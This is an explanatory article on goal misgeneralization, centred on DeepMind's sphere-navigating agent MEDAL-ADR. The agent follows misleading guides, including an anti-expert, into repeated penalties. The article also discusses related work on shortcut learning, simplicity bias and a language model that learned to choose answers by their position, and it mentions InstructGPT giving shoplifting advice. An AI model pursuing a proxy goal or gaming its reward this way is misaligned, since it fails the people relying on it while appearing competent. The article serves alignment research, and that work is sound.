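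An agent can also follow some routes that it cannot fully remember. To measure recall, the researchers divided the agent's score over 1,800 steps by the guide's score over the first 900, after which the guide disappeared. A perfect follower with no memory gets 1, and an agent that also remembers perfectly gets 2. In a flat world with five spheres, MEDAL-ADR remembered every type of route, including those that crossed themselves several times. It also remembered routes among four spheres, a number it had never trained with, and the simplest routes among six. It followed six-sphere routes with many crossings perfectly but remembered them less well.

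Difficult landscapes had a similar effect. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the ratio fell below 1 when the terrain and obstacles were both slightly more difficult than any the agent had met in training. The agent could still follow almost perfectly, but it could no longer remember the route. Larger worlds, where a full round takes more steps, also lowered the score. The researchers suggest that a larger memory and training on longer sequences might help. An agent that follows its guide equally well in two worlds may therefore be able to manage without it in only one of them.

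### Four phases of training

In the simplest version of the sphere task, the agent needed a guide only temporarily. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained it with dropout and the attention loss on four spheres in a small, flat world, and kept the difficulty constant. The world is 16 metres wide in the 2022 paper and 20 in the 2023 version, but both describe the same four phases, each based on one representative run.

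| Phase | CT in training | Score | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploring | Low | Hardly improves | Learns to move and explores |
| 2. Following | Rises to 0.75 | Rises | Follows the guide to the spheres |
| 3. Remembering | Approaches 1 | Rises further | Repeats the route while the guide is hidden |
| 4. Becoming independent | Falls towards 0 | Still rises | Finds the order by experiment |

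The agent's rising score shows that it no longer gained much from the guide because it could do the task alone. Judging by CT alone, the agent would seem to have ended up roughly where it began.

In the fourth phase, the agent tries spheres, works out the order from the results and then runs the cycle faster than the guide. The guide, a scripted bot, always passes through the centre of each sphere, but touching the edge is enough to earn the reward.

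With four spheres, an agent loses little reward by experimenting. The first sphere always gives +1. Either of its two neighbours in the cycle is a correct second choice, so a random choice among the remaining three is right with probability 2/3 and has an expected reward of 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3. If the choice is wrong, that sphere must lie opposite the first one, which settles the order. If it is right, the agent chooses between the last two spheres, and either result settles the order. An agent that remembers and reasons perfectly therefore never needs to make more than one mistake.

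The first random choice becomes less attractive as the number of spheres grows. Its expected reward is 0 with five spheres and −0.2 with six, and one mistake no longer reveals the full order.

Bhoopchand and colleagues report that, even with four spheres, agents did not begin to experiment without earlier social learning from the guide. They describe following as a bridge to the ability to adapt. An agent that moves almost at random makes too many mistakes to discover that the spheres have a fixed order, while one that has followed a guide has already collected long runs of reward in that order.

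Ndousse and colleagues' learner, by contrast, could explore for itself at first and became reliant later. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the training schedule is a plausible reason. Their learner had guides in every episode, so being able to work alone brought it no extra reward, whereas the sphere agent's guide kept disappearing, so every improvement in that ability brought more. If this explanation is right, a learner can follow a guide without becoming permanently dependent on it, provided it has enough time without the guide and the task is easy enough to solve by experiment.

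### Why the best agent never became independent

MEDAL-ADR did not reach the fourth phase because its designers used ADR to prevent it, keeping the tasks difficult enough for the guide to remain useful.

ADR gives each feature of the task, such as the size of the world, a range of possible values. In Bhoopchand and colleagues' version, the system draws new values every ten minutes and measures the agent's CT in three special episodes, one for each condition in the formula. It widens a range by one step if the average CT at the edge of that range is above an upper threshold, and narrows the range if the average is below a lower threshold.

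The researchers first used ADR to vary only the size of the world, starting from the same 16-metre world with four spheres as in the 2022 account of the four phases. Whenever CT rose above 0.8, the largest permitted world grew by a metre, up to 37 metres. CT rose to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7 for the rest of the run, and the agent never entered the fourth phase. This is the most direct evidence that ADR prevented independence, because the two runs began with the same task and differed mainly in whether the worlds grew.

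For MEDAL-ADR, the system controlled seven features: the size of the world, two measures of how bumpy it was, the density of two kinds of obstacle, the speed of the guide and the dropout probability. The system kept CT in training between thresholds of 0.75 and 0.85. The agent took about 100 hours to reach the lower threshold in small, simple worlds. The ranges then began to widen, and the whole run lasted more than 300 hours.

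The formula for CT shows what this band implies for an agent working alone. If the agent never outscores its guide, A_full and A_half are at most E, so

CT ≤ 1 − A_solo/E, and therefore A_solo ≤ (1 − CT)E

At a CT of 0.75, the agent can earn at most 25% of the guide's score when alone, and at 0.85 at most 15%, though an agent that outscores its guide could do somewhat better. Keeping CT this high therefore meant that the agent's solo score had to stay low compared with the guide's.

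ADR can hold an agent back only if it raises the difficulty before the agent learns to experiment. While the agent is learning to remember, its CT rises, the tasks get harder and the guide becomes more useful again. But if the agent became independent, its CT would fall, and ADR would make the tasks easier, as it does when they are too hard. That would make independence easier still.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* says the researchers avoided the fourth phase for reasons of "expediency". They wanted an agent that was good at learning from others in many different worlds, and they left the independent behaviour to later work that would train such an agent further.

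ADR also clearly helped agents learn. In complex worlds, an agent that trained on the same range of tasks without any gradual increase in difficulty reached only about half of MEDAL-ADR's CT, and one that faced the hardest tasks from the start hardly learned at all. Some gradual increase seems necessary, but the researchers did not have to base it on CT. They preferred CT to the raw score because the maximum score falls as worlds get larger. Dividing the solo score by the guide's score would also correct for this, and raising the difficulty only when that ratio rose would favour independence. The DeepMind papers do not describe such an experiment.

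MEDAL-ADR therefore fails when it has no guide from the start partly because of how its designers chose to train it. An agent in the fourth phase has to use its rewards as evidence of the order, because nothing else reveals the order when the agent is alone. MEDAL-ADR had the same reward input but much less reason to learn to use it. It was also the agent that the researchers paired with misleading guides.

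## What happens when the guide's aims change

Every guide that MEDAL-ADR trained with headed for the correct spheres. After training, its developers and a second DeepMind team paired it with guides that moved erratically, switched to a wrong route or took one from the start. The agent's weights stayed fixed in these tests, so it could respond to a penalty only through its reward input and its memory.

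### A clumsy guide

The developers first added random noise to the movements of a scripted bot that was still heading for the correct spheres. The worlds were flat, 23 metres wide, and empty except for five spheres. The bot was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the remaining 900.

They measured recall as in their other tests, but always divided the agent's score by that of a noiseless bot. A noisy bot scores lower, so dividing by its score would have made the agent look better as the bot got worse.

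According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the agent could work out and remember the route with up to 30% noise. At 50%, it still succeeded by following the bot while the bot was there. Above 50%, the bot's own path no longer showed a usable route.

Recall probably failed earlier because it requires more information. A follower only has to see which sphere the bot enters next, while an agent that must later continue alone has to work out the whole order from the bot's wandering path. An erratic bot is also likely to complete fewer rounds in 900 steps. The test doesn't show whether the agent can reject a bad guide, because following remained a good policy at every noise level up to 50%.

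### A guide that switches to a wrong route

In another test, the bot visited the spheres correctly for 900 steps, then stayed but switched to an incorrect route. The agent followed it. The evidence is a plot of a single episode in the 2022 paper, and the journal version omits this plot.

The agent probably had the correct order in memory by then. At the scripted bot's usual pace in a flat 32-metre world, 900 steps are enough for more than two rounds of five spheres. When a bot disappeared after 900 correct steps, the agent continued on the correct route alone. But when the bot changed its route instead, the agent followed it, even though continuing from memory would have earned it more reward.

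A likely reason is that dropout had made recall useful only while the bot was hidden. Whenever the bot was visible in training, its path matched the remembered order, so the agent never had to choose between them.

### A wrong route repeated from memory

The developers also had the bot run an incorrect route for the first half of an episode and then removed the bot. The agent followed the bot, then kept running the incorrect route alone. Both versions of the paper plot one such episode, with crosses at the moments when the agent entered a wrong sphere.

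The agent was repeating a route from memory, even though its reward input registered repeated penalties. It cannot simply have been staying close to another avatar, because no bot was in sight. Bhoopchand and colleagues call this behaviour "objective misgeneralisation" and consider it unsurprising, since the agent had met only near-perfect guides in training. They propose training with more varied guides.

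### The anti-expert

Because single episodes can't show how large or regular the failure is, Shah and colleagues measured it over many. They switched off the dropout, so the partner stayed throughout, and paired MEDAL-ADR with an expert, a random bot and an anti-expert that always goes to an incorrect next sphere. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds in 32-metre worlds with obstacles and five spheres.

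With five spheres, a bot can be wrong every time. Number the spheres 1 to 5 in the correct order. From sphere 1, the correct next choices are its neighbours, 2 and 5, and the wrong ones are 3 and 4. A bot that always skips one sphere visits 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and then 1 again, and breaks the order at every step. The first sphere of an episode gives +1 and each later one gives −1, so an agent that copies k visits scores

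1 − (k − 1) = 2 − k

The agent did about as well as the expert when the expert was its partner, but "far worse than a random policy" when its partner was the anti-expert. Shah and colleagues plot the averages with 95% confidence intervals, but the only figures in the text are for comparison: an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

The formula gives a rough lower limit for MEDAL-ADR's average score. The expert bot of Bhoopchand and colleagues averaged 23.5 in flat 32-metre worlds without obstacles, so a perfect copy of an equally fast anti-expert would score about −21.5 there. Obstacles slow both players and reduce the number of visits, so MEDAL-ADR's average probably lay between −21.5 and zero, though any more exact number would be a guess.

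The videos published with the paper suggest that the behaviour is typical. Shah and colleagues picked the clips of the sphere agent at random, whereas for two of their other examples they mainly show clips that they label as cherry-picked. The random clips also show the agent following the anti-expert.

The random bot is harder to interpret because the paper's appendix does not define how it moved. If it moved aimlessly, it would seldom enter a sphere, and a follower would score close to zero. If it chose its next sphere at random, a follower would lose about 0.2 reward per sphere in the long run, a fifth of what it would lose by following the anti-expert. This is because two of the other four spheres are correct after a mistake, but only one is correct after a correct choice, since the direction is then settled.

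### Why getting stuck is better

Shah and colleagues compare this failure with another in the same agent. When they flipped its observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent in that state gains or loses little reward.

When paired with the anti-expert, the agent still navigated around obstacles and entered one sphere after another. Each extra visit loses a point under the formula above, so better navigation lowers the score. An agent half as fast would lose roughly half as many points.

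The agent could have avoided most of the loss with little skill. If it had stood still after its first penalty, it would have finished with a total of 1 − 1 = 0. It was therefore depending on the guide, whether or not it could have found the correct order by itself.

Incompetence is also easier to notice. An agent stuck at the edge of the map is visibly failing, but one that follows an anti-expert can move as purposefully as one that follows an expert, so an onlooker would need to see the score to know that anything was wrong.

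### The definition of goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for the failure with the anti-expert. They define it by what a model can do and what it does.

They count a model as capable of a task in a given setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting a language model's prompt or training on a small amount of extra data. They call behaviour consistent with a goal if the model already performs the corresponding task well, without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting,

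- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The flipped agent fails the last condition because its behaviour doesn't achieve anything. The capability condition excludes models that fail because the intended task is too hard for them. Shah and colleagues added it to an earlier definition, under which a policy only had to act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward.

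A low score alone does not show that a model is pursuing another goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also tests its policies in levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal call for the same behaviour, and measures how well they achieve the proxy in levels where the two goals diverge. In one game, a mouse needs keys to open chests, and it can reach at most three chests in the levels where the goals diverge. If it carries more than three keys, it is probably giving too much priority to collecting them.

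Pairing the sphere agent with the expert corresponds to levels where the goals agree, and the agent did well in that pairing. The equivalent of counting keys would be counting how many of the anti-expert's visits the agent copied. Shah and colleagues do not report this count, but a strongly negative score is indirect evidence of copying, because an agent can get one only by entering many wrong spheres.

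### Was the agent capable of the intended behaviour?

The capability condition is harder to check. According to Shah and colleagues, the agent would ideally follow the anti-expert to its first two spheres, notice the penalty at the second, and then explore to find the correct order. But MEDAL-ADR could not solve the task without a bot. If it could not explore, its failure beside the anti-expert was at least partly a failure of capability and might not fit the definition.

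One can reply that the agent only needs to be able to learn the intended behaviour with a little tuning, and sooner than a new agent would, even if it has never shown that behaviour before. The comparison with a new agent is a very low standard here, because the new agent that trained on five spheres with no bot learned only to avoid them. Almost any success would therefore count as faster.

A little tuning might be enough, but this is less certain because neither DeepMind team reports trying it on MEDAL-ADR. The best evidence comes from the simpler training run without ADR. In that run, an agent with the same kind of memory, dropout and attention loss first learned to follow and remember, then learned to find the order by experiment.

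However, that run used four spheres in a small, flat world, where experimenting earns more reward than it does with five. The agent also became independent as ordinary training continued, and the published account does not show that this happened quickly. The simpler run makes it plausible that MEDAL-ADR was capable in the required sense, but doesn't prove it.

An agent could also find the correct order by elimination, without exploring. Five spheres form ten pairs, five of which are neighbours in the correct cycle. A bot that visits 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and returns to 1 covers exactly the other five pairs. If the agent had concluded from its penalties that the bot was always wrong, it could work out the correct order after watching one full round. There is no sign that MEDAL-ADR could reason in this way.

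When the guide changes its route halfway through an episode, the agent only has to continue on the route it has already seen, and it does so without any tuning when the guide disappears. This behaviour fits the definition better than the anti-expert result does, although the published evidence for it is much thinner.

Someone who rejects the argument from tuning could still accept that MEDAL-ADR depends on its guide. The disagreement would be about whether to call the anti-expert result goal misgeneralization or a mixture of misplaced following and poor exploration. This affects the remedy, because an agent that can't find the order alone must learn to explore as well as when to stop following.

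### A goal or a habit?

In the text of their paper, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind describe the agent's unintended goal as following the partner. In a table, they call it "Imitate demonstration". In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a blog post about the paper, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) call it "follow the red agent".

These descriptions differ. An agent whose only goal was to follow the red avatar would have nothing to pursue once the avatar had gone, but MEDAL-ADR kept running the wrong route. The goal of imitating a demonstration fits this behaviour, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do when the bot demonstrates a correct route and then an incorrect one.

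The results can also be explained without attributing a goal to the agent. An agent that habitually follows any avatar in view, and repeats the last route when no avatar is there, would follow the anti-expert, change routes when its guide does, and repeat a wrong route after the guide leaves.

Shah and colleagues' definition allows this reading. They base it on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. They say explicitly that a model can have a goal without an internal representation of it or a "desire" to pursue it. A sufficiently effective habit of following therefore counts as a goal under their definition.

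Other definitions are stricter. The earlier account of goal misgeneralization used a framework called Agents and Devices, which compares the explanation that a system pursues a goal with the explanation that it merely maps inputs to outputs. The term mesa-optimization applies to a trained model that searches for actions that serve an objective it explicitly represents. Shah and colleagues treat this as a special case of goal misgeneralization and do not claim that their examples involve it.

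The best evidence for calling the behaviour a goal is that the agent varies its movements to keep up with its guide around obstacles, over bumpy ground and at different speeds, including in some conditions harder than those it trained in. A fixed sequence of movements could not do this. But training covered a wide range of conditions, so the network may just have learned a suitable response to each kind of scene.

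The agent's internal activity does not show how it would respond if the guide's aims changed. Some neurons indicate the guide's presence and the agent's visits to spheres, but these do not amount to an objective. The sphere neuron's activity was plotted for episodes with a perfect bot, a noisy bot, a bot that left or no bot, but not for any with a bot on a consistently wrong route.

The standard test for habits in animals is to reduce the value of an action's outcome and see whether the animal continues. By this standard, MEDAL-ADR's following looks like a habit, because it persisted when it brought penalties instead of rewards. However, the test requires the experimenter to know which outcome the animal was acting for. If the agent's goal is to follow, the outcome that matters is reaching the same sphere as the guide, and the agent could still do that with the anti-expert.

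*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes goals in a way that makes them less distinct from habits. Working in a deliberately simple setting, the researchers draw on models of associative learning, which describe how animals learn to link cues with outcomes. They propose that a few latent variables, meaning quantities inferred from behaviour, can describe an agent's goals, and that these variables change predictably during training. On this view, a goal is useful to a researcher if it predicts what the agent will do in a new situation, and it could arise from the same kind of learning as a habit.

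Both descriptions give the same predictions for the tests carried out so far. They could differ if the agent had to do something new to keep up, such as open a door that had closed behind the guide. An agent with a flexible goal of following might look for a way through, while one with only a habit would probably stop.

### An unplanned case and a recent relative

Shah and colleagues describe the sphere agent as an example found "in the wild", since the researchers did not train it to demonstrate this failure. Their paper thanks Edward Hughes, one of the agent's developers, for drawing their attention to it. They note that many of their other examples were deliberate demonstrations and so provide little information about how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice.

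Their only other real-world example is doubtful. The language model InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. But the people who judged its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so some of them may have preferred such advice, in which case the problem would be in the feedback.

The sphere agent therefore shows that the problem can arise in a system researchers built for another purpose, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues had to script an anti-expert to measure the failure. The 100 seeds per pairing provide new test episodes for an existing agent, so they can't show how many newly trained agents would behave the same way.

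The anti-expert test appears to have no published replication. The nearest recent work is *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), which simulates learners searching for rewards either alone or while observing an expert. Some learners became more likely to choose the expert's actions, and others adjusted the values they expected from those actions. None tried to infer what the expert wanted. The researchers then removed the expert and, in one experiment, swapped two of the rewards, which made what the learners had picked up from the expert partly out of date.

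They conclude that such simple forms of social learning can produce flexible representations of the environment. But the expert in this simulation did not pursue a different aim, and it was gone by the time the learners were tested, so the learners never had to choose between following it and pursuing their own rewards.

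## Why a correct reward does not settle what the agent learns

The sphere agent trained only beside guides that took a correct route, so even with a perfect reward function, an agent that checked its guide would earn no more reward than one that didn't.

### Two policies with the same score

Call everything the agent has observed, done and received so far in an episode its history. A policy covers every possible history, but training only adjusts the weights in response to histories that actually occur. Two policies could fit the sphere task:

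- **Blind following:** go where the guide goes.
- **Checked following:** go where the guide goes until its route brings a penalty, then leave it and search for the order.

Suppose every guide in training is right and the agent steers well enough never to touch a wrong sphere. The agent then receives no penalties, so it never has a reason to leave the guide. The two policies choose the same actions at every step and earn the same return, so an algorithm that learns from these returns cannot distinguish them.

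Shah and colleagues state the general form of this argument. If two settings of a network's weights both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data, the training score doesn't determine which one the network learns. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others, and on chance, such as the random starting weights. Shah and colleagues distinguish this problem from specification gaming, in which the designer's feedback itself favours the wrong behaviour. In the sphere task, the feedback was correct but consistent with more than one policy.

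The reward function assigns −1 to a wrong sphere even if a guide is standing in it. But this penalty affects the weights only if the agent enters such a sphere during training. Raising the penalty to −10 would not help, because with reliable guides it would mainly teach the agent to steer more carefully.

The agent's own behaviour also determines which histories occur. *Bad Habits* (2023) uses the term policy confounding for cases where the way an agent acts helps to create the misleading correlations it then relies on. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes the resulting habits as shortcuts that work only along the trajectories the agent usually takes. A follower that became better at following its guide would therefore experience less of what happens off the guide's route.

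The argument simplifies training. The sphere agent must have collected many penalties while it was still unskilled, and it could have learned from them that a penalty means the current route is wrong. The argument does not rule this out, because it shows only that the reward did not require the agent to learn this. However, in the published episode the agent kept running a wrong route after its guide had left, which suggests that it had not learned this rule.

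### What a penalty is evidence of

The argument can also be stated in terms of beliefs about the task. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that training a network with memory on many related tasks favours strategies that act as if they kept a probability for each possible task and updated it as evidence came in. The memory holds a running summary of that evidence. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on prediction and bandit tasks. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal agents, which earn the highest possible average return given how often each task occurs, and had a similar computational structure. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes the sphere agent as approximately Bayes-optimal in how it learns from others.

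A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, and here the training episodes supply it. Let q be the share of bad guides in training, b the chance that a visit on a bad guide's route brings a penalty, and e the chance that a visit behind a good guide brings one by accident. If penalties are independent of each other, the probability that the guide is bad after k penalised visits in a row is

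P(bad | k penalties) = q bᵏ / [q bᵏ + (1 − q) eᵏ]

With the invented values b = 1, e = 0.05 and q = 0.01, one penalty raises the probability that the guide is bad from 1% to 17%, a second raises it to 80% and a third to 99%. If q is zero, the probability stays at zero no matter how many penalties the learner receives. The ideal learner for a world without bad guides therefore attributes every penalty to bad luck or its own bad steering.

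Actual networks can fall short of this ideal. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for reaching it: some setting of the weights must produce the Bayes-optimal behaviour, and training must find that setting. Rare cases are a further limit. In the sphere task with e at 0.05, ten accidental penalties in a row would occur about once in ten trillion attempts, so the network would never encounter them in training. The formula still gives an answer for that case, but the network may do something else.

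### What checking costs and what it earns

In practice the two policies rarely earn exactly the same reward, because checking loses some of it. An agent that leaves its guide after a penalty will sometimes leave a good one. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Blind following earns 10 with a good guide and −8 with a bad one. Checked following earns 10 − c with a good guide, where c is the cost of checking, and 3 with a bad one, because the agent loses some reward before it finds the order alone. If a share q of the guides is bad, the average returns are

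Blind: 10(1 − q) − 8q = 10 − 18q

Checked: (10 − c)(1 − q) + 3q

Checking earns (11 + c)q − c more than following blindly, so it wins when

q > c / (11 + c)

For c = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5/11.5, or about 4.3%.

| Share of bad guides | Blind following | Checked following | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 9.50 | −0.50 |
| 1% | 9.82 | 9.44 | −0.39 |
| 5% | 9.10 | 9.18 | +0.08 |
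| 10% | 8.20 | 8.85 | +0.65 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 6.25 | +5.25 |

When q is zero, the gain is −c, so for any positive c, reward favours blind following, even though that policy will fail when the guide is bad.

A share of bad guides above the threshold may still be too small for the agent to learn to check. At 5%, checking raises the return by less than 1%, which random variation between episodes could easily hide. Even if checking did not reduce the return, its average advantage would be only 0.011 with one bad guide in a thousand, although it makes a difference of 11 when the agent is deployed beside a bad guide.

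The example also assumes that the agent can already find the order alone. If all it can do after a penalty is stop, it might earn 0 with a bad guide instead of 3. The threshold then becomes c/(8 + c), or 5.9% for c = 0.5. Early in training, when the agent explores badly, checking therefore brings less reward than it eventually could.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a general version of the point about small shares. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training levels separates the intended goal from a proxy, and that training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, that policy could be one that pursues the proxy everywhere. The theorem says such a policy exists, without saying how likely training is to find it. (The paper also proves that training against the agent's worst shortfalls would,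 in the ideal case, avoid the problem.)

The paper's experiments suggest that the risk is real. With levels drawn at random, agents pursued the proxy in two of the three games until about 10% of the levels separated the goals, and in the third until about 1% did. In another game, CoinRun, agents that had always found the coin at the right-hand end of a level ran past coins placed elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) found that placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of the training levels made a large difference. The share needed evidently depends on the task, as it depends on c in the example.

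Training can include information about the right goal without that information having much effect on what an agent learns. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples, worth +1 each, while monsters chased them. Shields protected the agents but earned no reward. In episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so agents did well by going for shields most of the time. When tested for 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps experienced enough time without monsters to behave almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

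### Fixed weights and continued training

The network receives a penalty through its reward input, but with fixed weights it can respond only as training has shaped it to. Because it trained with good guides, it had no incentive to learn to stop following one.

If training continued after deployment, penalties would also change the weights. The policy gradient makes actions less likely when a negative return follows them, so an agent that kept meeting anti-experts should gradually stop following, but only after incurring losses. In the invented example, blindly following a bad guide earns 11 less per episode than checking. If it took 1,000 such episodes to change the policy, the total loss could approach 11,000.

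Unlearning the habit also doesn't give the agent a way to find the order. The version of the sphere agent trained without a guide learned to avoid the spheres, and an agent that stopped following might end up doing the same. If it met only bad guides while relearning, it might also stop following good ones, because it would get no reward for telling them apart.

Shah and colleagues measured such losses in an agent that had no guide. The agent earned reward in a grid world by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase and no resets. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement brought more reward. Once it chopped well, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the world, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In other runs, the researchers set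 the minimum regrowth rate to zero. The agent then cut down every tree, and none could grow back, whatever it learned later.

The argument about training histories therefore still applies to an agent that never stops learning. At any moment, only its past experience has shaped its policy, and as it becomes more skilled it can reach situations it has not encountered before. The agent can recover through continued training if the damage is reversible and it survives long enough to learn from it.

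An agent may also keep old habits after new training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first goal, even those the second goal did not share. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

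The paper's model explains both effects. It gives each agent a short list of numbers, w, from which it calculates how much the agent values an object. If φ lists the features of the rewarded object, full training changes w to

w′ = w + [(v* − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here v is the value the agent already places on the object, v* is the value at which training stops changing v, and the matrix S describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. Except through such confusion, training changes only the features of the current goal. If v already equals v*, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. Training therefore does little to correct habits that already earn enough reward.

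How far this applies to guides is uncertain. The second stage in these experiments did not penalise the old goal, whereas following an anti-expert would incur a penalty at nearly every sphere. The researchers also used one type of network and one random seed per agent. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted behaviour almost as well, so the effect of order seems modest.

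### Which of the equally rewarded policies an agent learns

Experiments with coloured shapes show how much what an agent learns can depend on details unrelated to reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found a different explanation. The network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object appears in both red and green, so an agent can find it through either. When the researchers replaced the red test line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, while others still chose the gem. The agents shared a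 training procedure and differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the training levels.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The anti-expert tests used a single trained agent, so they could not have revealed such variation.

In the 2026 experiments behind the model above, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had seen. Both groups trained convolutional networks, a common design for images, with the same algorithm, but their mazes, objects and colours differed. How easy a cue is to learn therefore depends on how the input presents it, and a designer's intuition may be a poor guide to which cues are easy to learn.

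Different parts of the same agent can learn different cues. In CoinRun, the network that estimated future reward rated places next to the end wall highest, whether or not a coin was there, while the policy had learned to move right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the places the network rated highest. An agent following an anti-expert could similarly predict a poor return and keep following.

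Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network gives up a simple cue for a more complex one. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training data, with a total length of

L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because of the model's errors. A more complex model is preferred only when the bits it saves per example, multiplied by N, exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. On images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and marks, networks switched cues in the order the theory predicted.

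Checked following is blind following plus a condition and a way to search, so it presumably takes longer to describe. If bad guides never appear in training, the extra part does not improve the fit, and no amount of training data can justify the longer description. If they are rare, the improvement in fit outweighs the extra length only after a great deal of training. This is an analogy, because the theory concerns supervised learning from a fixed dataset, while a reinforcement learner's data change with its policy.

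A preference for simple cues is not inevitable either. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on images that combined an easy picture with a harder one. Networks with a standard activation function (the formula applied at each artificial neuron) relied mostly on the easy picture. Other activation functions shifted the preference towards one picture or the other, but did not completely remove shortcuts.

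The problem also occurs in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

Two features of the sphere agent's design may have favoured blind following. One is the auxiliary loss on the guide's position. The ablations are good evidence that this loss helped the agent learn to follow, but it is conjecture that the loss also made the agent less likely to check its guide. An agent that checks its guide also needs to know where the guide is, so the loss could help it learn either policy. The loss would favour blind following only if it made the guide's position easy to learn without similarly helping the agent judge the guide's reliability, and training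 therefore settled on the simpler policy first.

The other factor is how easily the agent can see the guide. The scanner already identifies avatars for the network, but to detect a bad guide the agent must connect penalties with a route over many steps. The best evidence that visibility matters comes from the minimax regret paper's game, in which a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies on a dish. Agents were more likely to pursue the dish when the observation encoded it in more input channels. Nobody appears to have varied a guide's visibility in the same way.

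A direct test would be to train many sphere agents with different seeds, vary the weight of the auxiliary loss and the visibility of the avatar, and count how many agents follow an anti-expert. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could run their maze experiment at that scale because each agent took about 40 minutes to train, whereas MEDAL-ADR took more than 300 hours.

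## Training with guides that are sometimes wrong

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, which first reported the sphere agent's failure, also proposed training the agent with many kinds of guide, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from its own. From this experience, the agent should learn to follow selectively, choosing what to learn from each guide and when to explore by itself.

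MEDAL-ADR's training varied its guide bots only in speed and in how often they disappeared. The paper describes this as making the guide less reliable, but the bots never headed for a wrong sphere. The paper also mentions further ablations of the guide's reliability, but their stated purpose was to see how reliability affects learning from a guide, not whether an agent learns to reject a guide that is wrong.

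None of the DeepMind papers reports a test of the remedy. Shah and colleagues repeated the proposal later in 2022. They show that more varied training helps in two games, CoinRun and the one with apples and shields, but neither has a guide. In the 2023 journal version, Bhoopchand and colleagues still say that varied guides "could" be used. It is unclear whether another group has since run the experiment. The evidence here is therefore indirect, and comes from guides that made honest mistakes and from games without guides.

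### What the bad guides would have to look like

The anti-expert, which enters a wrong sphere at every step, is one of many possible bad guides. Five spheres allow 12 circular routes if a route and its reverse count as one. In the sphere task, a follower earns +1 for each step between neighbours in the correct cycle and −1 for any other step, which gives the following totals per round.

| Guide's route | Number of routes | Correct steps per round | Follower's reward per round |
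|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cycle | 1 | 5 | +5 |
| Two neighbouring spheres swapped | 5 | 3 | +1 |
| Only two steps correct | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Anti-expert | 1 | 0 | −5 |

Following a guide that has swapped two neighbouring spheres still earns slightly more than standing still. An agent that leaves its guide only when its total reward falls would stay with this guide and miss four fifths of the reward it could earn on the correct route. To do better, it has to notice which steps bring penalties.

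A training set with too few kinds of bad guide could teach a new shortcut. If every guide in training is either an expert or an anti-expert, an agent could learn to respond to a penalty by taking the steps its guide avoids, because the steps an anti-expert never takes are exactly those of the correct cycle. This would work well in training but fail with a guide that has swapped two spheres. According to Shah and colleagues, the general difficulty is that designers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment.

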